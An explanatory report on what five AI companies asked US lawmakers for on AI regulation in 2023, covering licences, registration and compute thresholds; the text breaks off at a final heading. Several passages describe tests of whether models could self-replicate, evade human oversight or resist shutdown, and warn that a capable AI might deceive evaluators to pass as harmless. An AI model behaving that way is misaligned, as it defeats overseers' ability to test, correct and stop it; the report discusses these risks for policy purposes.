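# What OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked Washington for on AI regulation in spring and summer 2023

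## The five companies, their documents and the questions Washington was asking

Between May and September 2023, five American companies said publicly how they thought the United States should regulate artificial intelligence. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the technology to a mass audience, in November 2022. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had built its models into the Bing search engine. Anthropic, a smaller firm founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, made a rival chatbot called Claude. Google had its own chatbot, Bard, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, developed the Llama models. All five companies accepted some federal role, but they disagreed on whether a company should need permission to build a powerful model and whether it should be allowed to publish that model for anyone to copy.

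These products were built on foundation models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)'s *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) adopts the usual definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks. Most earlier AI systems did one job. A model might only score loan applications, for example, and a banking regulator knew where to look for it. Developers first train a foundation model on a large amount of text or images, and people find uses for it afterwards, so the same model can draft a legal letter, tutor a pupil and write software.

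That is awkward for American regulation, much of which is handled by sectoral regulators, agencies that each oversee one field such as medicines, aviation or banking. None of them is clearly responsible for the model itself. ChatGPT drew legislators' attention to this gap. It looked urgent after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which by the company's account passed a simulated bar exam, because nobody outside the companies could say what the next model would be able to do. Much of the argument that followed concerned only the small class of most advanced foundation models, which the industry also calls "frontier" models.

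### What NTIA asked

Most of the companies' written positions are replies to a request for comment, in which a federal agency asks the public questions and posts the answers in an open file called the docket. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, published its request in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official gazette, on April 13. It asked 34 questions and set a deadline of June 12.

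NTIA asked about accountability in a fairly narrow sense: how audits, assessments and certifications could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is lawful, safe and does what its maker claims, much as a financial audit lets investors trust a company's accounts. It had all kinds of automated systems in mind. Its examples included a New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring software and the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on model risk. ChatGPT appears by name in one question, the fifth, about how to tell people what happens inside products built on such models.

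None of NTIA's 34 questions mentions licences. But NTIA did ask whether the lack of a federal AI law was a barrier to accountability (question 26), whether rules should be sectoral or "horizontal" (the same across all fields), and which agency should enforce any new law (both in question 30). These questions left room to propose licensing, and OpenAI and Microsoft did. In its 2024 account, NTIA listed licensing among the things it had asked about, perhaps because some commenters had emphasised it so much.

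Two of the companies also narrowed the subject. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) concentrates on "highly capable and general-purpose AI models", and OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) deals mainly with the models OpenAI itself was building. Google, by contrast, reminded NTIA that generative AI is only one part of AI and that careless rules could hamper Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate, according to Torres in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*.

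NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations, of which some 48 per cent were industry, 37 per cent advocacy groups and 15 per cent research bodies. *Where are the good policy ideas?*, the AI company Imbue's own analysis of the docket, counted 52 corporations and 31 industry groups. Twenty of the corporations used the phrase "risk-based" to describe regulation, and of those, only Imbue argued against it. Calling for risk-based rules therefore did little to distinguish Google or Microsoft from the rest of industry.

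Commenters did disagree about licences. *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability*, which Sridhar and McComiskey wrote for BBB National Programs, a self-regulation body, reviews a sample of the comments. They found that some civil society groups favoured licences for high-risk models, while others feared that licences would let established firms dominate the market.

NTIA could not have granted the companies' requests because it advises on policy and does not write rules. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which NTIA published in March 2024, makes eight recommendations. They include a government registry of high-risk uses and compulsory independent evaluation or certification of some high-risk systems, in certain cases before release. They do not include a licence to train highly capable models.

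### The White House and the Senate

While the docket was open, the administration was also talking to the companies directly. On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, at the White House. Meta's chief executive did not attend. That day the administration also announced that leading developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models at DEF CON 31, a hackers' conference that August. In July, all five companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House.

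An enforceable government licence would almost certainly require an act of Congress, so the Senate was the more important audience for anyone who wanted licensing. The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law opened its hearings on AI on May 16 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked for a new agency to license the most capable models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed on July 25, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, on September 12. A week later Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, appeared before the Intelligence Committee. Google had no witness at these four hearings, so what it wrote is the only source here for its position.

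### Licence, registration and threshold

Three terms recur throughout the companies' proposals, and people in the debate often treated them as interchangeable. For example, a company might plan to train a model larger than any before it.

If the law requires a licence, a company needs the government's permission before it trains or deploys a model, depending on how Congress writes the law. The government can refuse permission, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it later. OpenAI pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as fields that already work this way.

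Under a registration requirement, a company must tell the government what it is about to train, on what hardware and with what safety plans, but it can then go ahead without waiting for an answer. The government learns about the training run in advance and has time to prepare.

A threshold is the line above which either duty applies. Legislators can draw it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or by capability, what the model turns out to be able to do. Compute is easy to count in advance, but capability is closer to what people worry about. OpenAI used both. It called the scale of its computing resources a "promising basis" for setting special duties, but described the licence as being for models likely to prove more capable than those already shown to be safe.

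Registration and licensing are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. Anthropic asked for large training runs to be registered and the resulting models tested against a risk threshold. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, deployment would halt, regulators would step in, and proper safeguards would have to be decided on "before allowing deployment". The scheme comes very close to requiring a licence to deploy, but only for models in that position.

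"Registry" is ambiguous too. Anthropic wanted developers to enter their training runs in a confidential registry before training began. Microsoft, by Torres's account, wanted a public registry of high-risk AI systems. A hospital's diagnostic software might well belong in Microsoft's registry but not in Anthropic's.

### What counts as a company's position

Many of the companies' employees publish their own opinions on AI policy. This report therefore treats a statement as a company's official position only if the company issued it under its own name or an executive made it while speaking for the company, for example as a witness before Congress. Anthropic's filing clearly qualifies, because the company wrote in its announcement, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, that the recommendations "capture some of Anthropic's core AI policy proposals".

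Research papers by company staff fail the test, even when they are about this subject. The obvious case is *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (July 2023), which *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) and much other work cite. Its 24 authors include employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. The paper treats licensing as a serious option, but it states that neither its authors nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it. If it counted, Google would appear on both sides of the question, because its staff helped write a paper open to licensing while the company told NTIA that it preferred a "multi-layered, multi-stakeholder approach", as quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). The test also excludes LeCun's many social media posts,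 but not what he told the Senate on Meta's behalf.

Official statements still differ in weight. Lawyers and policy staff usually review a filing, which then stays on the public record next to the questions it answers, whereas a witness in a hearing may be improvising. Altman, for example, asked senators for a new agency, but the comment OpenAI filed four weeks later supports licences without proposing an agency to issue them, and is full of phrases like "could be appropriate to consider". Where the two differ, the filing is probably the better guide to what the company would have stood behind, while the testimony is probably the better guide to what its chief executive wanted.

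Meta's position in 2023 is harder to establish, because no comment from it has been found in that year's docket. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability* covers no filing from Meta, and Torres does not mention one either. Imbue wrote that every major player seemed to have commented, but it did not name Meta. The docket holds some 1,450 documents, so a filing may still turn up. For now, the evidence is Mark Zuckerberg's July statement on the release of Llama 2, a model whose weights almost anyone could download, and LeCun's testimony in September. Meta did not set out its case to the agency at length until the following spring, when NTIA opened a separate docket on models with downloadable weights and the company filed Meta (2024). That filing is good evidence of what Meta believed by then, but weaker evidence of what it believed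 in summer 2023.

On May 22 OpenAI's leaders published a blog post on the governance of superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than any human expert. Three days later Microsoft released a white paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Google had published its own agenda the week before. Walker (2023), the company's president of global affairs, summarized it in a blog post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, and announced a longer white paper to go with it.

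| Date | Company | Document | Kind | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | OpenAI | Altman before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Testimony | A new agency to license models |
| May 19, 2023 | Google | Policy agenda, with a post by Walker | White paper and blog post | Opportunity, responsibility, security |
| May 22, 2023 | OpenAI | Post on governing superintelligence | Blog post | An international authority |
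| May 25, 2023 | Microsoft | *Governing AI* blueprint | White paper | Licences, safety brakes |
| June 2023 | Anthropic | NTIA comment | Agency filing | Registration, testing, red teaming |
| June 2023 | Microsoft | NTIA comment, 16 pages | Agency filing | Licences, a register of high-risk systems |
| June 12, 2023 | Google | NTIA comment, 33 pages | Agency filing | Existing regulators, with central advice |
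| June 12, 2023 | OpenAI | NTIA comment, 6 pages | Agency filing | Registration and licences |
| July 18, 2023 | Meta | Zuckerberg on the release of Llama 2 | Executive's statement | Open release |
| July 25, 2023 | Anthropic | Amodei before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Testimony | Testing and auditing of new models |
| September 12, 2023 | Microsoft | Smith before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Testimony | Licences, safety brakes |
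| September 19, 2023 | Meta | LeCun before the Senate Intelligence Committee | Testimony | Open release |
| March 2024 | Meta | Comment in NTIA's later docket on open models | Agency filing | Open release, common standards |

### The five positions in brief

OpenAI supported registration and licences for future generations of the most highly capable models, a scheme that would not have covered its existing products. It wanted sector-specific laws to continue governing particular uses.

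Microsoft asked for licences too. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of its filing, it wanted them for both the developers of foundation models and the providers of the infrastructure those models run on.

Anthropic wanted the government to know about large training runs in advance and to require outside red teaming of advanced models before their release. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm.

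Google preferred to keep existing regulators and have a central body advise them, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It called this arrangement "hub-and-spoke".

Meta wanted companies to remain free to publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By 2024 it was asking the government to focus on common standards for measuring risk, for both open and closed models.

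## Which models the rules should cover

Any licence or registration duty needs a threshold. The companies' 2023 documents describe thresholds based on training compute, on capability and on how people use a model. A rule based on use might cover software that diagnoses cancer and exempt software that sorts holiday photos, even if both run on the same model.

Google wanted the rules to depend on a system's intended use. Its May 2023 white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves special duties for "high-risk AI systems". It defines these as systems intended for applications that pose a "material risk of significantly harming people or property" or of cutting off access to essential services. The definition does not mention the size or ability of the underlying model. Google wanted the makers of such systems to document the intended uses and known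 risks, have independent experts (who could be the company's own staff) assess the risks, and disclose the results. Applications in medicine are plainly both risky and valuable, and Google admitted that rules aimed at the riskiest applications may also deter innovation in the most valuable ones.

OpenAI wanted a model's capability to determine whether the rules covered it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever asked that companies and open-source projects remain free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and they worried that strict rules for ordinary models would draw attention away from the ones that mattered. They did not say what the threshold was or how anyone would measure it. In OpenAI's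 later comment to NTIA, the test was whether a planned model was likely to prove more capable than models already shown to be safe, so the threshold would rise each time a developer showed that a stronger model was safe.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) contains the most definite plan. Microsoft wanted to license only a small number of very advanced models. It called compute a "tractable proxy" for capability, but an imperfect one that was unlikely to last because better algorithms would let developers get the same results with less compute. A capability threshold would last longer but be much harder to write. Microsoft therefore suggested starting with a compute threshold and developing it into a capability threshold "in short order". It also used the third criterion, proposing separate rules for AI that controls critical infrastructure and leaving most other applications to existing law.

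Much of compute's appeal is that it can be estimated before training, when there is no model to test. If the government wants companies to register a training run in advance or get a licence for it, it has to rely on compute or a forecast of what the model will be able to do. By Microsoft's account, such forecasts were poor, and the company had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only after releasing it to a controlled group of users. Compute does well on three criteria that California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires officials to consider when revising the state's own threshold: whether developers can know in advance that a rule applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

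### Anthropic's stopgap

Anthropic told NTIA that a training run of at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual multiplications and additions, could be grounds for an audit. In a separate answer, it called the same figure a "plausible bar for now" for registration. It described compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, to be used until researchers developed better evaluations.

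Anthropic argued against broad regulations based mainly on compute or dataset size. It wrote that they were likely to be "either over- or under-inclusive", and that computing thresholds go out of date as the technology advances. It preferred to judge models "of any size" by what they could do. To test for manipulation, evaluators could measure how far a model shifts the beliefs of a varied sample of people. To test for autonomy, they could check whether it can copy itself onto the internet and earn money.

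These answers are partly compatible. Regulators could use compute to decide which developers must register and submit to testing, then use the test results to decide which models face stricter duties. If the compute threshold covered too many models, some developers would have to fill out a form and go through a round of tests unnecessarily, which is tolerable. Covering too few models would be harder to fix. Anthropic wanted the government eventually to require evaluations of "all models" against a risk threshold, but the only trigger it could offer in 2023 would have left almost every model untested.

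President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the stopgap threshold of 10^26 operations in its reporting rule in October 2023, and California's SB 53 of 2025 uses it too, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### How much computing 10^26 operations is

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

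Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the six. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

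Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, which is about 1/120 of Anthropic's threshold.

The time needed to perform a given number of operations depends on the speed and number of chips. A good AI chip of 2023 could plausibly perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. The table shows the same calculation for some invented models.

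| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% | 2.4 days |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% | 18 days |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% | 104 days |
| 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100% | 289 days |

Ten thousand chips was a realistic number for a leading developer. The supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa opened in 2020 with slightly more than that, though its chips were older and slower. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the 289-day run would cost nearly $140 million. So in 2023 the threshold was far beyond what universities and most start-ups could reach, and probably above every model then on the market. The rule was for the next generation of models, which is what both Anthropic and OpenAI said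 they wanted.

An outsider could also use this arithmetic to check a developer's figures. A data centre operator knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can multiply these by the chips' speed to estimate the number of operations. The result is approximate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and many run about twice as fast when they store numbers less precisely. A regulator could easily tell a run of 10^24 operations from one of 10^26, but might have trouble confirming that a run reported as 9 × 10^25 was really below 10^26.

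### A small model with a dangerous skill

Suppose a developer further trains the 70-billion-parameter model above on virology until it can give real help to someone planning a biological attack. The extra training adds little compute, so the model's total stays at about a hundredth of the threshold and no rule applies.

A capability threshold would cover the model if somebody tested it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, describes how such a test can work. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers now specify in advance which results they would consider intolerable, such as a finding that the model could help people with only basic technical training make and use such a weapon.

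This sort of experiment is slow and expensive, and there are thousands of small models. OpenAI's exemption for models below a capability threshold does not solve the problem, because someone still has to establish that a model is below it. In practice, the developer or the regulator would probably assume so from the model's size, which would in effect restore the compute threshold.

Google's definition would probably miss this model as well, because it depends on a system's intended applications, and the developer may have intended only to help vaccine researchers. Google proposed to deal with hostile uses by other means, such as trade controls on particular software and information sharing between governments and companies.

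Anthropic also thought a product might need a new audit if its developer removed a classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers, even if nobody had retrained the model. Removing the filter takes almost no computing, but the product can then do things it could not do before. A rule based only on training compute would not cover this change.

### A large model that does no harm

Conversely, a company could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general language model for rarely spoken languages, train it inefficiently, and end up with a model less capable than ones people have used safely for years. That model would still be above the compute threshold.

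A crude threshold is easier to defend if it triggers registration than if it triggers licensing. To register, a company fills in a form, which Anthropic proposed should include the type of model and a safety plan, so an official could quite quickly recognise a training run that was nothing to worry about. To get a licence, a company has to wait for permission, possibly with its chips idle, and may be refused. This counts somewhat against Microsoft's plan, which would have begun the stricter system with the cruder criterion, and in favour of Anthropic's.

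Under a capability threshold, a company could in principle show that its model was harmless once it was built, but tests are better at finding a dangerous skill than at proving that none exists. Anthropic acknowledged that when its own testers fail to draw dangerous information out of a model, the information may still be there. OpenAI's criterion might exempt a company if it could persuade the government beforehand that its model would turn out mediocre, which would be an unusual argument for a developer to make, particularly while raising money.

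A rule based on use handles this one easily. Translating folk tales is not high-risk, however much computing went into it.

### A general model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital connects a general-purpose model to its patient records and has it suggest doses. The main danger is a wrong dose, and neither compute nor the usual capability tests is much help in predicting that. A model could suggest a wrong dose whether it is well above 10^26 operations or well below. Evaluations for weapons or autonomy will not show whether it confuses milligrams with micrograms in a badly scanned letter, or whether tired doctors stop checking its suggestions.

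The companies largely agreed here. Microsoft argued that people can often identify and test for real-world effects only at the application level, and that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration needed more AI experts to do it. OpenAI called the rules already developing in medicine, education and employment a critical part of accountability, and noted that a system's effects depend partly on its context and how people use it. Under Google's definition, the hospital's system would almost certainly count as high-risk and would therefore require documentation and expert assessment.

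The word "intended" is the weak point, because a doctor can type a patient's symptoms into an ordinary chatbot and its maker can reply that it was never meant for medicine. Google's proposal partly addresses this by requiring developers to list known inappropriate uses, but only for systems that are already high-risk. Companies also have some control over what counts as intended. In 2023 Anthropic treated medicine as a restricted business use, allowed only after extra vetting of the customer. That is sensible, but terms of service are an unreliable basis for a legal category because a company can rewrite them whenever it likes.

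OpenAI and Microsoft could accept a rule on how hospitals use AI and still want a separate rule for the most capable models, because the two rules address different dangers. Their main disagreement with Google was over whether a model could be dangerous enough to need its own rules before anyone had chosen a use for it. The example of the small virology model suggests that it could, but a compute threshold would miss that model.

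### What happened to the compute line

Microsoft's prediction that compute would not last as a criterion has held up well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which had itself suggested the 10^26 figure in 2023. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, an Anthropic employee clarified that the totals include the later stages of training as well as the first.

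Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better ways of designing and training models, which get more out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that rate held from mid-2023, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would have taken about 4.6 × 10^23 three years later, a reduction by a factor of 216. That is fewer operations than the 70-billion-parameter model in the table took. The estimate is an average that won't apply equally to every skill, and it doesn't mean that any laboratory can now match Claude with a few days of computing. But even a much slower rate, say threefold a year, would have cut the operations needed by a factor of 27 over the same period.

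Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were exceptions and did use more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold would still have covered the models that probably matter most. Nesov also pointed out that the amount of computing needed for the more dangerous capabilities is what counts. If a model at the level of Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and new techniques have made training about three times as efficient, a developer starting today would need about 10^26 to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, another threefold gain in efficiency would put that level of capability below the threshold.

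In 2023, the few most advanced models were also the possibly dangerous ones, so a single compute threshold could cover both. As training becomes more efficient, regulators have to choose between the two groups. To keep covering only the few most advanced models, they may have to raise the threshold as companies build bigger data centres. If they instead want to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, they have to keep lowering it, and the rules will eventually reach universities and small firms, which Microsoft and OpenAI had promised licensing would leave alone.

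### Whether capability tests are ready

Microsoft proposed moving to a capability threshold, but capability has also turned out to be hard to measure. In 2023 Anthropic warned that many people outside the industry wrongly assumed precise evaluations already existed for the things policymakers cared about. The foundation Open Philanthropy later wrote in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations "are not on track" for the role that policymakers and companies expect them to play.

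Tests become less useful for deciding which models to regulate as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model in 2020, GPT-3, scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from mathematics to law. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. The practical maximum is about 93 per cent because around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A threshold of 60 per cent set in 2020 would have covered no existing model then and many harmless ones a few years later. Tests for specific dangers should stay useful for longer, because helping a novice make a weapon is just as bad in 2026 as it was in 2023. But somebody has to keep building these tests, and they have to be hard enough to distinguish between the newest models.

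The newest models are hard to measure even with tests built for the purpose. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, the figure was up to 27 hours. METR has far more practice at measuring these capabilities than any American regulator, and it warns in the same report that they are getting harder to measure.

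In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing another possible measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss, together with other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and loss is a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss measures the result of training, so unlike compute it reflects improvements in algorithms. A developer can also calculate it without recruiting novices or writing exam questions, although companies would have to use the same text for their scores to be comparable.

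Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but cautioned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. A developer could therefore add a dangerous skill at that stage without changing the model's pretraining loss.

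## Licences for training and releasing highly capable models

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted any developer above a threshold set by legislators to need a licence. An official body would have to judge applications and check that licence holders keep to their conditions.

That body could license the training of a model, its release, or both. A model kept inside the company can cause harm if someone steals its weights, and releasing a model exposes the public to any dangers the developer missed.

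### One model, from notice to monitoring

The trillion-parameter model in the earlier table, which takes 10^26 operations and 289 days on 10,000 chips to train, would have been a natural candidate for a licence in 2023. Nobody wrote out the whole licensing procedure, but Microsoft listed enough conditions in its May 2023 blueprint to show how it might have applied to this model.

The developer first notifies the regulator that it is planning a large training run. If the law requires a licence to train, the developer must also show that it meets the conditions, such as being able to protect the model's weights from theft. It cannot start training until the regulator approves.

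Training then begins, with "multiple checkpoints along the way", though Microsoft did not explain what would happen at them. Testers might, for example, examine the unfinished model after each quarter of the run, or about every 72 days. If the half-trained model already gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen, the regulator could require tighter security before the run continued.

After training, the developer assesses the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or unexpected abilities. Its own staff and outside experts test the model at length. The regulator can then refuse a licence, allow release to a small group of customers, or allow general release for certain uses. Microsoft wanted control over deployment to depend on the level of risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk.

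The developer keeps monitoring the model after release. If users found a prompt that bypassed its safeguards, the developer would have to fix the problem, or the regulator could suspend its licence. That works for a model that people use through a company's servers. If the company had published the weights, suspending the licence would not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

### What Altman told the Senate in May 2023

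Altman was cautious in his opening statement on May 16. He said the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, according to *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing.

Altman became much firmer under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should be licensed too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for it. He also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take away a company's licence.

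John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Second, he wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. One would test whether the model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Third, he wanted independent experts to check whether models met the standards.

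Mazie Hirono of Hawaii could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. She also pointed out that the government could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing anybody. Altman accepted this. He wanted licences not for what models could do in 2023 but for what might come later, as companies approached artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

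Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman to define which systems a law would cover. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, though legislators might have to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

These answers do not make clear when a developer would need the licence. Altman told Kennedy about tests before deployment. But when Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about a six-month pause in development, Altman said that what mattered was audits, red teaming and safety standards that a model must pass "before training". Since a model cannot be tested before it is trained, he may have meant that the developer's precautions, or its previous model, should pass.

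Another witness, the cognitive scientist and frequent industry critic Gary Marcus, compared his proposed licence to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The developer would have to submit a safety case, a written argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, for qualified outsiders to judge. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. But when Graham asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes".

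### OpenAI's written proposal

In the comment it filed with NTIA on June 12, OpenAI suggested that developers "could be required to receive a license to create" models likely to prove more capable than those already shown to be safe. The word "create" means that developers would need the licence before training. Under the same proposal, the government could require licence holders to assess risks before deployment and to adopt the best available security and safeguards. OpenAI therefore seems to propose a single licence with conditions that apply through the model's release. It is less clear whether the regulator would review the finished model and decide again.

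OpenAI did not explain who would show that the earlier models were safe, or how. If a developer can vouch for its own models, it can raise the threshold for its next model by declaring the last one safe.

The licences that OpenAI cited as precedents work in different ways. Aviation authorities approve the design of an aircraft and separately certify the airlines that fly it. A drug company needs approval for each new medicine, after trials on patients. A bank's charter lets it do business and offer new savings accounts without further approval. American regulators have traditionally required one licence to build a nuclear plant and another to operate it.

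AI laws modelled on bank, drug and nuclear licensing would differ greatly from one another. Under a bank-style licence, OpenAI would qualify once as a competent developer and submit to inspections. Under a drug-style licence, it would have to justify every major model. A nuclear-style system would come closest to separate licences for training and release. OpenAI did not choose among them and acknowledged "many open questions" in the design.

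### Microsoft's version

In its blueprint nine days after the hearing, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licensing and backed a new regulator to run the scheme. It argued that society should not depend on developers' good judgment and self-restraint, because some would use AI as a weapon and others would underestimate the dangers.

Microsoft gave the licensing regime three goals. The first was to ensure that developers meet safety and security objectives when they build and deploy highly capable models. Most of the conditions in the walk-through above serve this goal. The second was to keep information flowing between licence holders and the regulator, so that officials would learn of important developments in time to act. The third was to provide a basis for cooperation with countries that share the same aims. Microsoft noted that moving model weights across a border was "currently trivial",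 so a purely American licence could address only part of the problem.

Microsoft described a licence "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, but its chart of the scheme separated the two. At the model level, the chart listed safety and security requirements before release, then a licence to deploy the model for permitted uses. It placed the licence for training one level down, with the data centres, which would need their own licences. Microsoft may have intended to attach the training permission to the facility, or it may not have decided yet.

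| | OpenAI, June 2023 | Microsoft, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Creating a model likely to be more capable than those shown to be safe | Developing or deploying a highly capable model |
| When the regulator decides | Before training | Before deployment, and apparently before training too |
| Conditions | Risk assessment before deployment; state-of-the-art security and safeguards | Notice of large runs, risk assessment, internal and external testing, checkpoints, controlled deployment, monitoring |
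| Limits on use | Not specified | Licence covers permitted uses |
| What the company left open | How to design registration and licensing | The exact threshold and detailed requirements |

Microsoft's plan was stricter and more detailed. A developer with permission to train a model could still be refused permission to release it, or be allowed to release it only for some purposes. Neither company proposed a pass mark or a deadline for the regulator's decision, or explained how a developer could appeal against a refusal. Those details would largely determine how restrictive the licence was.

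The other companies did not call for model licences. Neither Anthropic's comment to NTIA nor Google's policy agenda recommends them, although the power to halt deployment that Anthropic proposed would sometimes have the same effect.

### No agreed test to license against

In 2023 nobody had a standard for highly capable models like the one a driving examiner has for competent drivers. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in the week of Altman's testimony, argued that he and his allies had not explained how their scheme would work. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told the newsletter that she was "a little perplexed" by the proposal.

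After Altman recommended pass-or-fail tests to the Senate, Senator Kennedy asked him in writing for the specific list of tests a model must pass before deployment. Altman (2023) replied five weeks after his recommendation, on June 22, in *Questions for the Record*. He gave no list for OpenAI's own models, but described a process that the company was "constantly refining". A safety board specially reviewed models likely to have much greater or newer capabilities, and small changes to existing models got only some of the tests. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of requests of a certain type that the model must refuse. At other times it judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point.

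One reply is that a regulator does not need a fixed test. OpenAI relied on expert judgment when it released GPT-4, and officials with the same evidence could do so too, with less financial stake in the decision. Marcus's safety case would work this way. The drawback is that officials would have discretion over what counts as sufficient proof. A company that had spent over $100 million on training would want to know in advance what it had to prove, and if the regulator refused it a licence, a court might ask what the company had been required to prove.

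The newsletter also warned that an extremely capable AI, the kind licensing is supposed to guard against, might be good enough at deception to pass as harmless. Microsoft reported that experts at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and had concluded that neither could. This gave some reassurance about the models of 2023, but a good result is convincing only while models are too weak to fake one. That is a reason to start testing early, to keep monitoring models after release, and not to treat a licence as proof of safety.

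Some tests might also be unconstitutional. Several senators were worried about misinformation, but Kaminski thought American courts would probably strike down a law requiring a licence to generate political speech with AI, because they would see it as prior restraint, which means censoring speech before it occurs. A licence that depends on whether a model can help build a weapon is probably easier to defend. Altman's first example to Ossoff was a model that can change people's beliefs, and a test for that ability is close to the kind courts would probably reject.

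### Delay and mistakes

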